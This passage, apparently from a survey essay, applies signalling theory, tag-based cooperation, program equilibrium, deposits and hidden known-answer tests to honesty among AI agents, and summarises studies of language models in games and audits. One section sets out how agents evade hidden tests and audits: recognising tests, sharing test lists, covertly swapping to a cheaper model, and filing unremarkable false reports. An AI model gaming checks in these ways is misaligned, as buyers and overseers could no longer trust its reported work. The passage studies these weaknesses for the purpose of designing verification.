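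The experiment had nine versions, which varied two costs independently. The first was the cost of the stronger signal to a high-quality sender, who paid 100 forints to send it, sent it for free or received 100 forints for sending it. The second was the extra cost of choosing the stronger signal over the weaker one, which was zero for everyone, 1,500 forints for everyone, or 1,500 for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones. Honesty was an equilibrium only when this extra cost differed between senders, because the reward was between 200 and 1,500 forints.

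| What varied | Share of honest signals | Share of correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality senders received 100 | 59.4% | 54.8% |
| They paid nothing | 57.0% | 52.7% |
| They paid 100 | 60.3% | 51.5% |
| No extra cost for the stronger signal | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| Same extra cost for both types | 55.9% | 51.8% |
| Higher extra cost for low-quality senders | 71.0% | 58.1% |

The amount honest senders paid had no significant effect on honesty, but the difference in extra cost between high-quality and low-quality senders had a large one. This supports Zahavi's critics, but the experiment was a harsh test of his argument. The payments to and from honest senders were small compared with the 1,200-forint reward. The experiment also counted any positive cost as a handicap, even in a version where high-quality senders paid 100 for either symbol and low-quality senders paid nothing.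 Zahavi's argument relies on low-quality senders being unable to afford the signal, so it gives no reason to expect honesty in that version.

Even in the best condition, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders chose the weaker signal, but only about 65% of high-quality senders chose the stronger one. Although an honest equilibrium existed, people only partly learned it over 20 rounds.

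### Indices

An index can be honest without being costly because a sender without the property can't produce it. Lachmann and colleagues mention stripes that make an animal's body size easier to judge. The stripes cost almost nothing, and a small animal gains nothing by having them. Their model in which overstating is fatal comes close to describing an index, since a signal that nobody can fake is like one that is infinitely costly to fake. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues likewise treat physical constraints as one way honesty can arise, compatible with trade-offs.

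Software agents have few natural indices, because they have no bodies and their files are easy to copy. The best candidates are results that are hard to produce but easy to check. If an agent says it has proved a theorem, it can hand over a proof in a formal language, and a proof-checking program will accept or reject it. An accepted proof shows that someone proved that exact statement, but not that this agent found the proof or that the statement captures what the user wanted.

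A sender can also withhold evidence that it can't fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economic analysis, contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which senders can stay silent but can't lie. In that case, silence can be informative. Suppose every coding agent could attach a tamper-proof record of how many files it had read. Agents that had read everything would attach it. The planning agent would infer that the others had read less, so agents that had read almost everything would attach theirs too, to avoid being mistaken for those that had read much less. In theory, this continues until only the agents that read the least stay silent. It fails if producing the records takes too many resources, or if the planning agent doesn't know that a record exists.

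### Why some lying can persist

Signals can be useful without being completely honest. Suppose a false claim of competence costs an incapable agent $6 on average, whether or not the planning agent believes it, while a true claim is still free and being hired is still worth $10. One agent in four is capable. The planning agent gains $5 by hiring a capable agent and loses $5 by hiring an incapable one.

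If the planning agent believed every claim, all the incapable agents would lie and make $4 each. Three quarters of the claims would then be false, so the planning agent would do better to ignore them. But if it ignored them, lying would cost $6 and earn nothing. The incapable agents would then stop lying, and the remaining claims would be worth believing again.

The balance is a hybrid equilibrium, in which some players vary their behaviour at random and none can gain by changing what they do. A third of the incapable agents lie, so half of all claims are false, and the planning agent breaks even on average when it believes one. It believes 60% of claims, so a liar expects to earn $6 and pay $6.

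In this example, raising the penalty to $8 still leaves a third of the incapable agents lying, because that share depends only on what the planning agent stands to gain or lose. But the planning agent now believes 80% of the claims, which helps the honest agents. Lying stops only when the penalty exceeds $10.

Lying can also persist because it is rare. If 80% of agents were capable and the penalty were $6, every incapable agent could lie and the planning agent would still do best by believing everyone. Its average gain would be $3 per claim, even though a fifth of the claims would be false.

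*An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* compares such partly honest systems with the handicap principle. These systems also have some experimental support. In their report on the student experiment, Számadó and colleagues cite work by Rubin and colleagues in which partly informative communication developed between people whose interests conflicted. Proving that an honest equilibrium exists doesn't show that the players will reach it, because a dishonest one may exist too.

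### Language models as players

Game theory assumes that players understand their payoffs and pursue them consistently. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, give some idea of how far language models fit this assumption. They ran 26,880 games between pairs of agents, with both agents in a pair built on the same model (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3). All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

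Each agent's prompt told it to be cooperative or selfish. In some games the agents could write to each other in English. In others they had to send ten numbers, in decimal or hexadecimal (which also uses the letters A to F), and nobody told them what the numbers meant. For comparison, there were also games in which agents had to output random numbers, games in which the researchers' program inserted random numbers, and games with no messages. The second agent saw the first one's message before writing its own, and both saw the full exchange before choosing whether to cooperate.

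The pairs played four standard games, either once or for ten rounds. The clearest prediction concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents cooperated, each got a penalty of 1. If only one did, the cooperator got 5 and the defector got 0. If neither did, each got 3. An agent that wants the lowest penalty should defect whatever the other does, so theory predicts no cooperation in a single game, with or without free messages.

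| Model and pair, single Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation in one condition | Cooperation in another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, both selfish | 0% with no messages | 14% with English |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, both selfish | 2% with English | 53% with decimal numbers |
| DeepSeek-V3, both selfish | 33% with English | 74% across all other conditions |
| Mistral Large, both cooperative | 59% with inserted random numbers | 95% across all other conditions |

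GPT-4o came closest to the theoretical prediction, which is partly why Buscemi and colleagues used it as their reference model. The other models departed from the prediction in different ways. English made selfish GPT-4o agents slightly more cooperative and selfish DeepSeek agents much less cooperative. Mistral Large mostly acted out the personality in its prompt, yet cooperation between two cooperative agents was disrupted by random numbers that carried no information, which players in the theory would ignore.

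When the agents sent decimal numbers, the five most common symbols made up between 65% and 100% of each model's output in single games, and the most common ones came from the payoffs. In Snowdrift, where each player prefers the other to do the work, a cooperative GPT-4o agent often sent ten 3s, the reward for joint cooperation. Its selfish partner answered with ten 5s, the reward for leaving the work to the other.

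This doesn't reliably predict what the sender will do, even though it looks like a code. In Stag Hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if both players do it, the same exchange of 4s and 3s occurred in 18 of 50 GPT-4o games. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of those games and defected in nine.

Buscemi and colleagues also tested whether an agent's decisions varied with the numbers it received. In single games, they found a significant link in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game, pair and number format when agents had to communicate in numbers, and in 23 of 57 when agents were only asked for random numbers. They found none in 53 combinations with inserted numbers. Chance alone would produce about three significant links per group on average.

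They read this as evidence that agents respond to each other's numbers, but the test as they describe it has a weakness because it pools both agents' decisions. In a mixed pair, the cooperative agent always receives the selfish agent's numbers, and vice versa. Numbers and decisions could therefore be correlated because both reflect the assigned personalities, even if neither agent paid attention to the messages. Numbers inserted from outside wouldn't produce this correlation, so comparing against them doesn't rule out this explanation. Some agents clearly did read the messages. One received the start of the Fibonacci sequence, continued it, and then defected.

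The study gives little reason to assume that these models will behave like the players in the theory. It doesn't test costly signals, because models gave up nothing to send a message and the penalties were only numbers in a prompt. The higher deception rates in DecepEval's pressured tasks suggest that models react to incentives in their instructions, but nobody has yet shown that they would lie when the penalty is $8 and stop when it is $12.

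The theory may fit an agent's operator better than the agent itself, because the operator pays the costs, receives the fees and can replace a model that loses money. Penalties do little about honest mistakes, but Spence's kind of signal can expose an incapable agent that believes it is capable. The operator will see the agent's higher bill, because each sample problem costs an incapable agent three times as much as a capable one, whatever the agent believes.

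## Shared marks by which cooperators recognise each other

Agents could do without costly signals and penalties if cooperators could recognise each other. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, lets them notice the mark in others, and makes them help anyone who has it. Such a gene could spread because its carriers help each other, even if they are strangers. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as an example of such a mark, so biologists call this the green-beard effect.

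Software agents could easily copy the idea. Suppose some operators add the word "greenbeard" to their agents' Agent Cards, and these agents review code for free for any agent whose card has the same word. A review is worth $3 to the agent that gets it and costs the reviewer $1 in computing time.

### Why cheats take over

Anyone can copy the word for free, so an operator can put it on the card of an agent that never reviews anything. Suppose marked agents are paired at random, and each makes one request and receives one. Helpers see only the mark, so they help every agent that has it. Let h be the share of marked agents that help, b the benefit of receiving a review and c the cost of giving one.

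- A marked helper expects hb − c.
- A marked non-helper expects hb.

A marked agent that doesn't help earns c more per round than one that does, whatever the value of h. If 80% of marked agents help, a helper makes $1.40 per round and a non-helper $2.40. If operators copy whichever strategy earns more, h falls. Once it drops below c/b, here one third, a helper loses money and would do better without the mark, since unmarked agents neither give nor get reviews and so break even. Eventually no marked agent helps, and the mark no longer identifies cooperators.

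Helpers could still win if they met other helpers more often than the cheats do. Let p be the chance that a helper's partner helps, and q the same chance for a marked non-helper. A helper then expects pb − c and a non-helper qb, so helping pays better when

p − q > c/b

This is a form of Hamilton's rule, which explains when natural selection favours altruism between relatives. Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004) extend that reasoning to arbitrary marks in *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*. When meetings are random, p and q are equal, so the condition fails however little the helper gives up.

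In some organisms, a shared mark reliably identifies cooperators because they can't have the mark without the behaviour. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, give the example of a social amoeba in which single genes control both. Cells with such a gene stick to other cells that carry it, and by sticking they both recognise and help each other. A mark like this is an index, unlike a word on an Agent Card, which nothing ties to what the agent does.

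### A simulation and its hidden rule

An influential simulation seemed to show that arbitrary marks could be enough. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, gave each of 100 simulated agents a tag, which was a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. Agent A helped agent B if

|tag of A − tag of B| ≤ tolerance of A

Helping lowered the helper's score by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. In each generation, every agent had three chances to help, each time with a randomly chosen partner. The program then compared each agent with another and gave an offspring to whichever had the higher score. Offspring inherited their parent's tag and tolerance, but had a 10% chance of a completely new tag and a 10% chance of a small change in tolerance.

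Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents took 73.6% of their chances to help. They had no memory of past encounters and no information about how others behaved.

The rate of helping rose and fell repeatedly. Tolerances were wide at first, and agents with low tolerance did well because they received help from many others and gave it to few. In a typical run, the rate of helping fell to 43% by generation 70. Then a group with similar tags happened to prosper, and soon 75–80% of the population was within each other's tolerance. Tolerance in the group drifted upwards until a mutant appeared with low tolerance and a tag close to everyone else's. It received the group's help and gave almost none, so its descendants replaced the group. The rate of helping then recovered because these descendants had inherited the same tag and helped each other.

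The result depended on the settings. With two chances to help per generation instead of three, the rate of helping was only 4.3%. With three chances, raising the cost of helping from 0.3 to 0.5 cut the rate from 73.5% to 24.7%.

In 2002 the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt pointed out that the model had no real cheats. Tolerance couldn't go below zero, and the difference between two identical tags is zero, so every agent had to help any agent with an identical tag. As a successful group grew, up to 97% of its members had the same tag and so couldn't refuse to help each other.

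Roberts and Sherratt reran the simulation with one change, which let tolerance fall slightly below zero so that an agent could refuse to help anyone. The rate of helping fell from 73.6% to 1.48%.

Riolo and his co-authors conceded that identical agents had to help each other in their model, but replied that the new version produced too many agents that never help. This is plausible, because under the model's settings about 16% of mutations to an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 would make its tolerance negative, so that it never helps. Riolo's team reported that cooperation could return when such mutants were rarer, or when a separate trait switched helping on and off, though their published reply gives no rates. The reply supports the model under some conditions, but it doesn't help much with software agents, whose operators can switch off helping whenever that benefits them.

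### Secret handshakes

The economist Arthur Robson studied a similar mark in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). In his model, a few mutants appear in a population that has settled on an inefficient behaviour. They send a free signal, switch to the better behaviour with anyone who returns it, and act like the rest of the population with everyone else. This "secret handshake" lets the mutants do better with each other and no worse with the majority.

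Whether the gain lasts depends on the game. Suppose all agents exchange data in an old format that earns them $1 each. A new format would earn them $2 each, but a mismatch earns nothing. Agents with the handshake use the new format among themselves and the old one with others. An agent that fakes the handshake but keeps using the old format earns nothing, because the formats don't match. The new format can therefore replace the old one permanently.

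The Prisoner's Dilemma is different because a faker gains by taking the help and returning none. Robson found that the handshake can bring about cooperation only temporarily in the single-round game. If the same players meet repeatedly, he argues that cooperation is "ultimately inevitable". Agents can therefore use a mark that takes no effort to produce to agree on a format, but a planning agent shouldn't release a refund on the basis of one.

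Wiseman and Yilankaya find in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* that a handshake can invade a population of defectors even when it is costly. But a fee that is the same for everyone is burned money, in Kartik's sense. It lowers everyone's payoff equally, so fakers still earn c more than cooperators.

Cooperators could instead keep changing the mark. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, players help only those with the same mark. Cooperators with a red mark do well until red defectors appear and take over. Then a few blue cooperators arise by chance among the red defectors. They help each other and not the reds, so they spread until blue defectors appear.

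Traulsen and Nowak give a simple way to see when cooperators come out ahead. Suppose there are K possible marks.

- Against a defector with the same mark, they play an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperators get b − c from each other and −c from defectors, while defectors get b from cooperators and nothing from each other.
- Against a defector with a different mark, cooperators get b − c from each other, and every other meeting is worth nothing.

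There are K − 1 other marks, so the second contest can arise K − 1 times as often as the first. Adding up the payoffs with these weights gives K(b − c) − c for cooperators and b for defectors. Cooperators have the larger total when

b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1)

The benefit must be more than three times the cost with two marks, but 1.2 times is enough with 11. Three marks would be enough for the $3 code reviews.

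Even when the condition holds, cooperation repeatedly collapses, and cooperators are more common than defectors only on average over time. The condition also assumes that players rarely change, and that when one does, every combination of mark and behaviour is equally likely. In a variant where the mark and the behaviour mutate separately, the benefit has to be very large compared with the cost. Large populations are also a problem, because they may always contain a few defectors with every possible mark, leaving cooperators no mark that is free of defectors.

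The assumption about random change is especially doubtful for software. Cheats in the model can find the new mark only by chance, just as cooperators do, but an operator who wants free code reviews can read the cards of the agents currently giving them and copy the mark within seconds.

### Helping the neighbours

Cooperation lasts better when agents deal mainly with their neighbours. In *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, Hammond and Axelrod (2006) simulated agents that each had one of four colours. Each agent inherited one rule for partners of its own colour and another for everyone else, so it could accept help from agents of its own colour without returning it. In some versions, agents met at random. In others, they lived on a grid of 50 by 50 sites and dealt only with agents on the four adjacent sites, where they also placed their offspring.

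| Version | Altruists, cost one third of benefit | Help given | Altruists, cost two thirds of benefit | Help given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random meetings, no colours | 4.6% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Random meetings, colours | 22.0% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Neighbours, no colours | 74.4% | 75.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Neighbours and colours | 89.0% | 74.2% | 68.0% | 56.1% |

Colours alone did little, which supports Roberts and Sherratt's criticism. Neighbourhoods worked because offspring stayed close to their parents. Helpers and cheats each lived mostly among their own kind, which makes p larger than q.

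Adding colours to neighbourhoods made more agents altruists, but it did not increase help when helpers gave up little (agents helped at 74.2% of opportunities, against 75.3% without colours). Most of these altruists helped only their own colour. Colours did increase help when helpers gave up a lot, because they protected helpers at the edge of a group from neighbours of another colour.

Agents that trade over the internet have no such neighbourhood by default. A group of companies could create one by having their agents deal mostly with each other, but the protection would then come from controlling who gets in, and the mark would add little.

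### Programs that read each other

A cheat can copy a mark and leave out the behaviour. It can't do this if the mark is the program that decides the behaviour. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has each player submit a program to a shared computer, which lets every program read the others as text before it chooses a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit this one:

"If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

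Two copies of the program have the same text, so both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the original program defects. The player who switched then gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is worse than mutual cooperation. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. In the earlier condition, p is 1 and q is 0, so cooperation is stable whenever the benefit of receiving help exceeds the loss from giving it.

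Tennenholtz also proves a much more general result. In any game, a program equilibrium can produce any combination of strategies that gives each player at least the payoff it could secure if the others tried to hurt it. Every player submits the same program, which contains the agreed strategies and a list of punishments. If one player's program is different, the others play the strategies that keep that player's payoff as low as possible.

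Identical text is a very strict test, because two programs that behave in exactly the same way will defect against each other if one has an extra comment. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a less fragile method, in which a program simulates the other one and responds to what it would do. Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, so Oesterheld's program occasionally skips the simulation and cooperates. However, *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* proves that simulation can't achieve everything in Tennenholtz's general result unless the programs have access to the same random numbers.

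All this relies on the shared computer running the same program text that it compares. Tennenholtz also assumes that the players carry out the moves their programs choose. If each agent runs on its owner's machine instead, an operator can show a partner the cooperative program and run a different one, so the partner needs separate proof of which program is running.

Even that may not be enough for language model agents. Tennenholtz's programs are short, have no loops and read only each other. A language model agent's behaviour also depends on its model, instructions, memory and the documents it has just read, and many models generate text partly at random. Two agents with identical code can therefore act differently if a prompt injection reaches one of them.

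### Measured similarity

Agents may be able to cooperate without seeing each other's code if they know how alike they are. Oesterheld et al. explore this in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026), that work gives learning agents a credible signal of how different they are, but leaves open how anyone would produce one.

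Suppose two agents each help if the measured difference between them is small. One operator secretly changes its agent to refuse, and the measurement detects this with probability r. If it does, the other agent refuses as well. Staying with the rule is worth b − c and switching is worth (1 − r)b, so the rule is stable if r is at least c/b. For the $3 reviews, the measurement has to detect a third of such changes. It can be quite crude, but it has to respond to a change from helping to refusing. A score that compares how two agents write English would miss an instruction for one of them to refuse all requests.

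Kundu and colleagues study a different reason to cooperate: an agent considering a switch to refusal believes its partner will, with some probability, make the same switch. The calculation is the same, so in the example a probability of one third is enough. But here the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, and that choice doesn't change the score or cause the partner to react. Evidential decision theory accepts this reasoning, while causal decision theory rejects it because the partner's choice doesn't depend on the agent's.

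Kundu and colleagues told nine language models that they were playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent whose similarity to them was between 0% and 100%, in steps of 10%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 90% or 100%.

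These scores weren't based on any measurement, and the models' cooperation mostly didn't depend on one. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated in some runs when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. When Kundu and colleagues calculated scores from real benchmarks, the choice of benchmark made little difference, and Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that were random noise. For these models, the score works much like the word "greenbeard", so anyone who can write a high number into the prompt can get the cooperation.

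The models cooperated more consistently when they judged similarity themselves. They read the other model's answers and reasoning, and systematically rated it as highly similar to themselves. But a model that rates nearly every other model as similar can't exclude cheats, because it gives them the same high score as cooperators.

Kundu and colleagues note that two language model agents are exact copies only if they have the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. They propose measuring similarity from the agents' decisions and reasoning instead, which avoids inspecting any of these. But the result applies only to the agent as tested, and its operator can still change its instructions before it receives its first request.

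## Deposits, known-answer tests and random checks

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can decay when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one (a "lemon") offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on offer gets worse and buyers offer less. Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that agents which advertise skills to each other face the same problem.

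### Equal advertisements, unequal agents

An A2A Agent Card lists an agent's skills, and an MCP server lists its tools and the inputs they take. Mittal points out that neither has a field for how often the results are correct, so a reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish identical advertisements.

Suppose half the available coding agents repair code correctly 92% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. A correct repair is worth $100 to the shop, so it will pay at most $73.50 for an agent picked at random. If reliable work costs its operator $80, the reliable agents leave the market, even though the shop would pay $90 for one it could identify. The remaining agents are worth $55 each. Operators can also stay in the market and stop spending money on reliability, since it doesn't raise their price. Mittal proves that reliable agents leave and operators cut spending on reliability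 when advertisements are free and buyers can't verify them.

Mittal's proposed "Trust Layer", which would sit above A2A and MCP, combines three standard remedies from economics. The first is signalling. An agent would advertise, for example, that it summarises legal clauses correctly about 91% of the time, and would name the benchmark, its size and date, the agent version tested and the claim's expiry date. Buyers could rerun the benchmark, which makes the number harder to inflate. The second is screening, in which the buyer sets a task whose answer it already knows or relies on an attestation from an independent evaluator. The third is reputation, through which an agent that makes a false claim loses future business.

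Let g be what an agent gains if buyers wrongly believe it is reliable, and let c be the cost of keeping up that false claim. If reliable agents can prove themselves for free, buyers can tell them from unreliable agents when c is greater than g. If the proof costs reliable agents something too, it must cost them less than g and unreliable agents more than g, as in Spence's model.

The paper is an argument and contains no new measurements of real agents. In its simulation, the average reliability buyers get falls to 55% without the Trust Layer and stays near 92% with it. But the simulation contains no language models, and Mittal chose the reliability figures, so it only illustrates the algebra.

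The model also does not fit well with the failure that worries Mittal most, in which an agent sincerely overstates its own ability. The model assumes that every provider knows how reliable it is and chooses what to advertise.

### How often to check

A deposit raises the cost of a false claim and lets the buyer check less often. Suppose a job pays w, and doing it properly costs the agent's operator e. The operator puts down a deposit D, and the buyer checks a random share p of finished jobs. If the operator skipped the work, a check always reveals it, and the operator loses the pay and the deposit.

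- An operator that does the work earns w − e.
- An operator that skips it and lies expects (1 − p)w − pD, which equals w − p(w + D).

Honesty pays at least as well when

p ≥ e/(w + D)

If a job pays $10 and the work costs $4, the buyer has to check 40% of jobs without a deposit. A $30 deposit reduces that to 10%, and a $390 deposit reduces it to 1%. If the buyer checks by repeating the work, at $4 per check, the $30 deposit cuts the average cost of checking from $1.60 to 40 cents per job.

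This rule assumes that the operator lies only to save effort. A dishonest operator might also gain G from the lie, for instance by sharing an undeserved refund with the customer. The buyer then needs p ≥ (e + G)/(w + D). If G is $120 and the operator keeps it even when caught, a $30 deposit is useless because the required checking rate would exceed 100%. The $500 deposit from the original refund example lowers the required rate to 24%.

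Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study agents that handle other people's money. In their model, an agent either earns its fee honestly or steals part of the money, loses its deposit and starts again with a poor reputation. Let t be the share of the money it can steal, m its fee, r the cost of starting again (both as shares of the money handled) and a the cost of locking up each dollar of deposit. Ignoring effort and future business, theft doesn't pay if the deposit, again as a share of the money handled, is at least

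(t − m − r)/(1 − a)

For example, suppose an agent handles $1,000, can steal half of it, earns a 10% fee, needs $50 to start again and loses 5 cents on every dollar it locks up. In theory, the deposit must then be at least about $368, assuming the agent always loses it after stealing. If buyers miss some thefts, the deposit has to be larger.

Honest operators also bear the cost of locking up money. At 5% interest a year, a $30 deposit held for a day costs less than half a cent. But a deposit backing the claim that a software design will still be sound in five years must be held for all five, which costs about $7.50, more than the $6 profit on the job. Deposits therefore suit claims that buyers can check soon.

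Gatta and colleagues show that a larger deposit can make theft more attractive in a simplified case where reputations barely change. A thief loses the deposit once, while an honest agent forgoes the return on it every period. Suppose the money could earn 8% per period elsewhere and the operator discounts future income at 5%. Locking up $100 then costs $8 per period indefinitely, which is worth $160 today, so an established agent may prefer to steal and forfeit the $100. This case seems unusual, since an operator that can earn 8% elsewhere would normally discount the future at about that rate. Paying interest on deposits would avoid the problem.

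### When the checks are wrong

Real checks miss some lies and fail some honest work. Let q be the chance that a check catches a lie and f the chance that it wrongly fails honest work. An honest operator now expects w − e − pf(w + D), while a liar expects w − pq(w + D), so honesty pays when

p(q − f) ≥ e/(w + D)

If checks catch 80% of lies (q) and wrongly fail 5% of honest jobs (f), the buyer in the $30 example has to check 13.3% of jobs instead of 10%. If q is no higher than f, no deposit helps, because honest operators whose jobs are checked lose their deposits at least as often as liars do.

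At the lowest checking rate that works, an honest operator's average loss to wrongful punishment is fe/(q − f), or about 27 cents per job here, regardless of the deposit. A larger deposit allows fewer checks, so wrongful punishments become rarer but more expensive. With the $30 deposit, an honest operator loses $40 about once in 150 jobs. With a $390 deposit, it loses $400 about once in 1,500 jobs, which could bankrupt a small operator.

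Poor checks can also drive honest operators away. If a check catches half of all lies but wrongly fails 30% of honest jobs, an honest operator loses an average of $6 per job to wrongful failures, which is its entire profit.

*TRUST* (2025), a proposed system for auditing the reasoning of language models, allows for honest mistakes. Human auditors vote on pieces of reasoning and earn a reward for each correct vote. They may lose part of their deposit for an incorrect vote, and the probability is higher if their record is poor. This spares a good auditor who makes an occasional mistake, but it is harsher on an honest auditor who gets the difficult cases, because each mistake makes them more likely to lose money on the next one.

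### Hidden tests

Volunteer computing projects, which split a huge calculation among thousands of strangers' computers, faced false work reports long before language models did. In a search for one rare number, nearly every participant will honestly report finding nothing, and someone who never ran the search can report the same. Paying participants makes this kind of cheating tempting. Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, proposed hiding known answers, called ringers, in the work.

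In a simple version, the organiser secretly picks a few inputs from the participant's share and computes their outputs. It sends only the outputs and asks the participant to find the inputs that produce them. The participant doesn't know where these inputs are, so it has to search its whole share to be sure of finding them all.

A buyer can hide known-answer tasks in an agent's work in the same way. If an agent skips a share s of its tasks at random and n of them are hidden tests, the chance that it skips at least one test is

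1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

An agent that skips 20% of its tasks has about an 89% chance of skipping at least one of ten tests. If it skips only 5%, the chance is 40%, and the buyer would need about 45 tests to reach 90%.

Deterrence takes fewer tests than reliable detection. If every batch contains one hidden test, an operator that skips a share s of the work loses its pay and deposit with probability s. In the $10 job without a deposit, skipping saves the operator 4s dollars but loses it 10s dollars on average, so skipping any share is unprofitable. In *Distributed Computing with Payout*, Golle and Stubblebine likewise design their scheme for participants motivated by money.

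These figures assume that an agent which does the work always passes the tests, which is reasonable for arithmetic but not for tasks that need judgement. Smyth and colleagues found that agents reported 83.2% of planted defects when they had read all the lines needed to see them. Suppose the shop plants ten defects among the files and an agent has an 83.2% chance of finding each one it reads. Only 16% of agents that read every file would find all ten. If the shop accepts seven or more, about 7% of those agents would still fail, and only 44% of agents that skip a fifth of the files would fail. The shop would have to plant many more defects to separate the two groups well.

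### Choosing what to check

MilkyWay@home, a volunteer project that models the stars around our galaxy, varies its checks with the importance of the result. *Fitting the density substructure of the stellar halo with MilkyWay@home* (2018) describes how volunteers' computers score possible models of the galaxy and the project keeps a pool of candidates. Before a new result enters the pool, another volunteer must obtain the same score. If five attempts produce no two matching scores, the project drops that candidate. For results that wouldn't change the pool, the project rechecks at least 10% of the work from trusted volunteers, at a rate that depends on how their last ten results turned out.

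This is a sensible use of limited checks, and a shop could do the same by verifying every refund above $100 and sampling the rest. But a lazy participant then has a reason to report something unremarkable, since such reports are checked less often. In code review, the unremarkable report is "no problems found", which is also easy to give without reading the files. If the buyer checks only reported bugs, a reviewer can make this false report with almost no risk.

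### How agents can beat the tests

A hidden test works only if the agent can't recognise it. An agent that skips 20% of its tasks has an 89% chance of being caught by ten tests if it recognises none of them. If it can recognise half of all tests and does those properly, while still skipping 20% of everything else, the chance falls to 65%. If it can recognise nine in ten, the chance is 18%. Operators can share lists of tests they have seen, so buyers need a steady supply of new ones that look like ordinary work. Mittal notes that good tests are expensive to design and proposes that buyers share the results through attestations. But a test's answers are more likely to leak if many buyers use it.

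A test result also applies only to the model that was tested. An operator can pass with a strong model and then switch to a cheaper one. In Mittal's design, test results expire after a set time and any change of version triggers a new test. This works when operators announce their changes, but an operator can hide a switch by leaving the version number unchanged. The buyer therefore has to keep testing during ordinary work, and may take a long time to detect a switch. If 2% of jobs are tests and the cheaper model fails a fifth of them, the first failure takes 250 jobs on average.

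Tests are also weaker when errors occur together. The 89% figure assumes that the ten tests are independent. If all ten cover the same module and the agent skips a fifth of the modules, the tests will catch it only if it skipped that module, and the chance of that is 20%.

The same problem affects buyers who compare several agents' answers, since similar agents can make the same mistakes. Mittal argues that even a large majority can be confidently wrong, but doesn't measure how much the agents' errors overlap.

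Shared errors matter less in a chain of agents where every step has to be right. In Mittal's example, three agents that are each right 85% of the time produce a correct final result about 61% of the time if their errors are independent. If a check catches and corrects half the errors at each step, this rises to 79%. Even if the errors are not independent, the result with checks is correct at least 77.5% of the time. The assumption that the check catches half the errors is more fragile, because a checker built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors that the agent makes.

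### Random checks on an agent's reasons

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, randomly check the reasons an agent gives for a proposal. In their experiment, one GPT-4.1 agent acts as a trader and another as a risk manager. The trader proposes a trade with a short explanation and fills in four fields: the trade's purpose, whether its risk is within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes is bounded, and how confident the trader is. With a set probability, an audit compares some or all of the fields with the facts. Bańka and Chudziak use "Explanatory Equilibrium" to mean a situation in which agents keep giving reasons that others can partly verify without having to check everything. They don't claim that it is an equilibrium in the strict game-theoretic sense.

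Half the trades were close to the limits but within them, so the risk manager should have approved them. It approved more than 96% of these when the trader filled in the fields. When the trader sent only the proposed trade, approvals fell to about 9% with no audits and to zero when every trade was audited. Much of this gap follows from the setup, since the risk manager's rule was to reject borderline trades that came without the fields. The experiment also didn't test a trader that explained itself only in ordinary prose, so it can't show whether the structured fields helped more than the same information in prose would have.

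Bańka and Chudziak also varied the trader's payoffs. Let V be its gain from getting a forbidden trade approved and L its penalty if an audit catches a false report. If true and false reports take equal effort to write, lying brings no expected gain when the chance of detection is at least V/(V + L). This is equivalent to the audit rule. The audit rate was 30%, so the chance of detection was at most 30%.

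| Gain V | Penalty L | Detection needed to deter lying | Forbidden trades among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

The penalty should have deterred lying only in the last row, but forbidden trades were rare in all three rows. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the audits restrain deception. The figures don't establish this, because the trader behaved well even when lying should have been profitable. GPT-4.1 may simply have reported the facts it was given, whatever the payoffs.

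Bańka and Chudziak's test of smaller audits has a similar problem. Forbidden trades made up 0.6% of approvals when audits checked one random field and 1.0% when they checked all four. They attribute this to deterrence. But 26% of the full audits found a fault, while the one-field audits found none. If each fault lay in a single field, a random check of one field should have found at least a quarter of them. The one-field audits therefore seem to have missed faults, and something else probably kept forbidden trades rare.

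### Experiments with deposits

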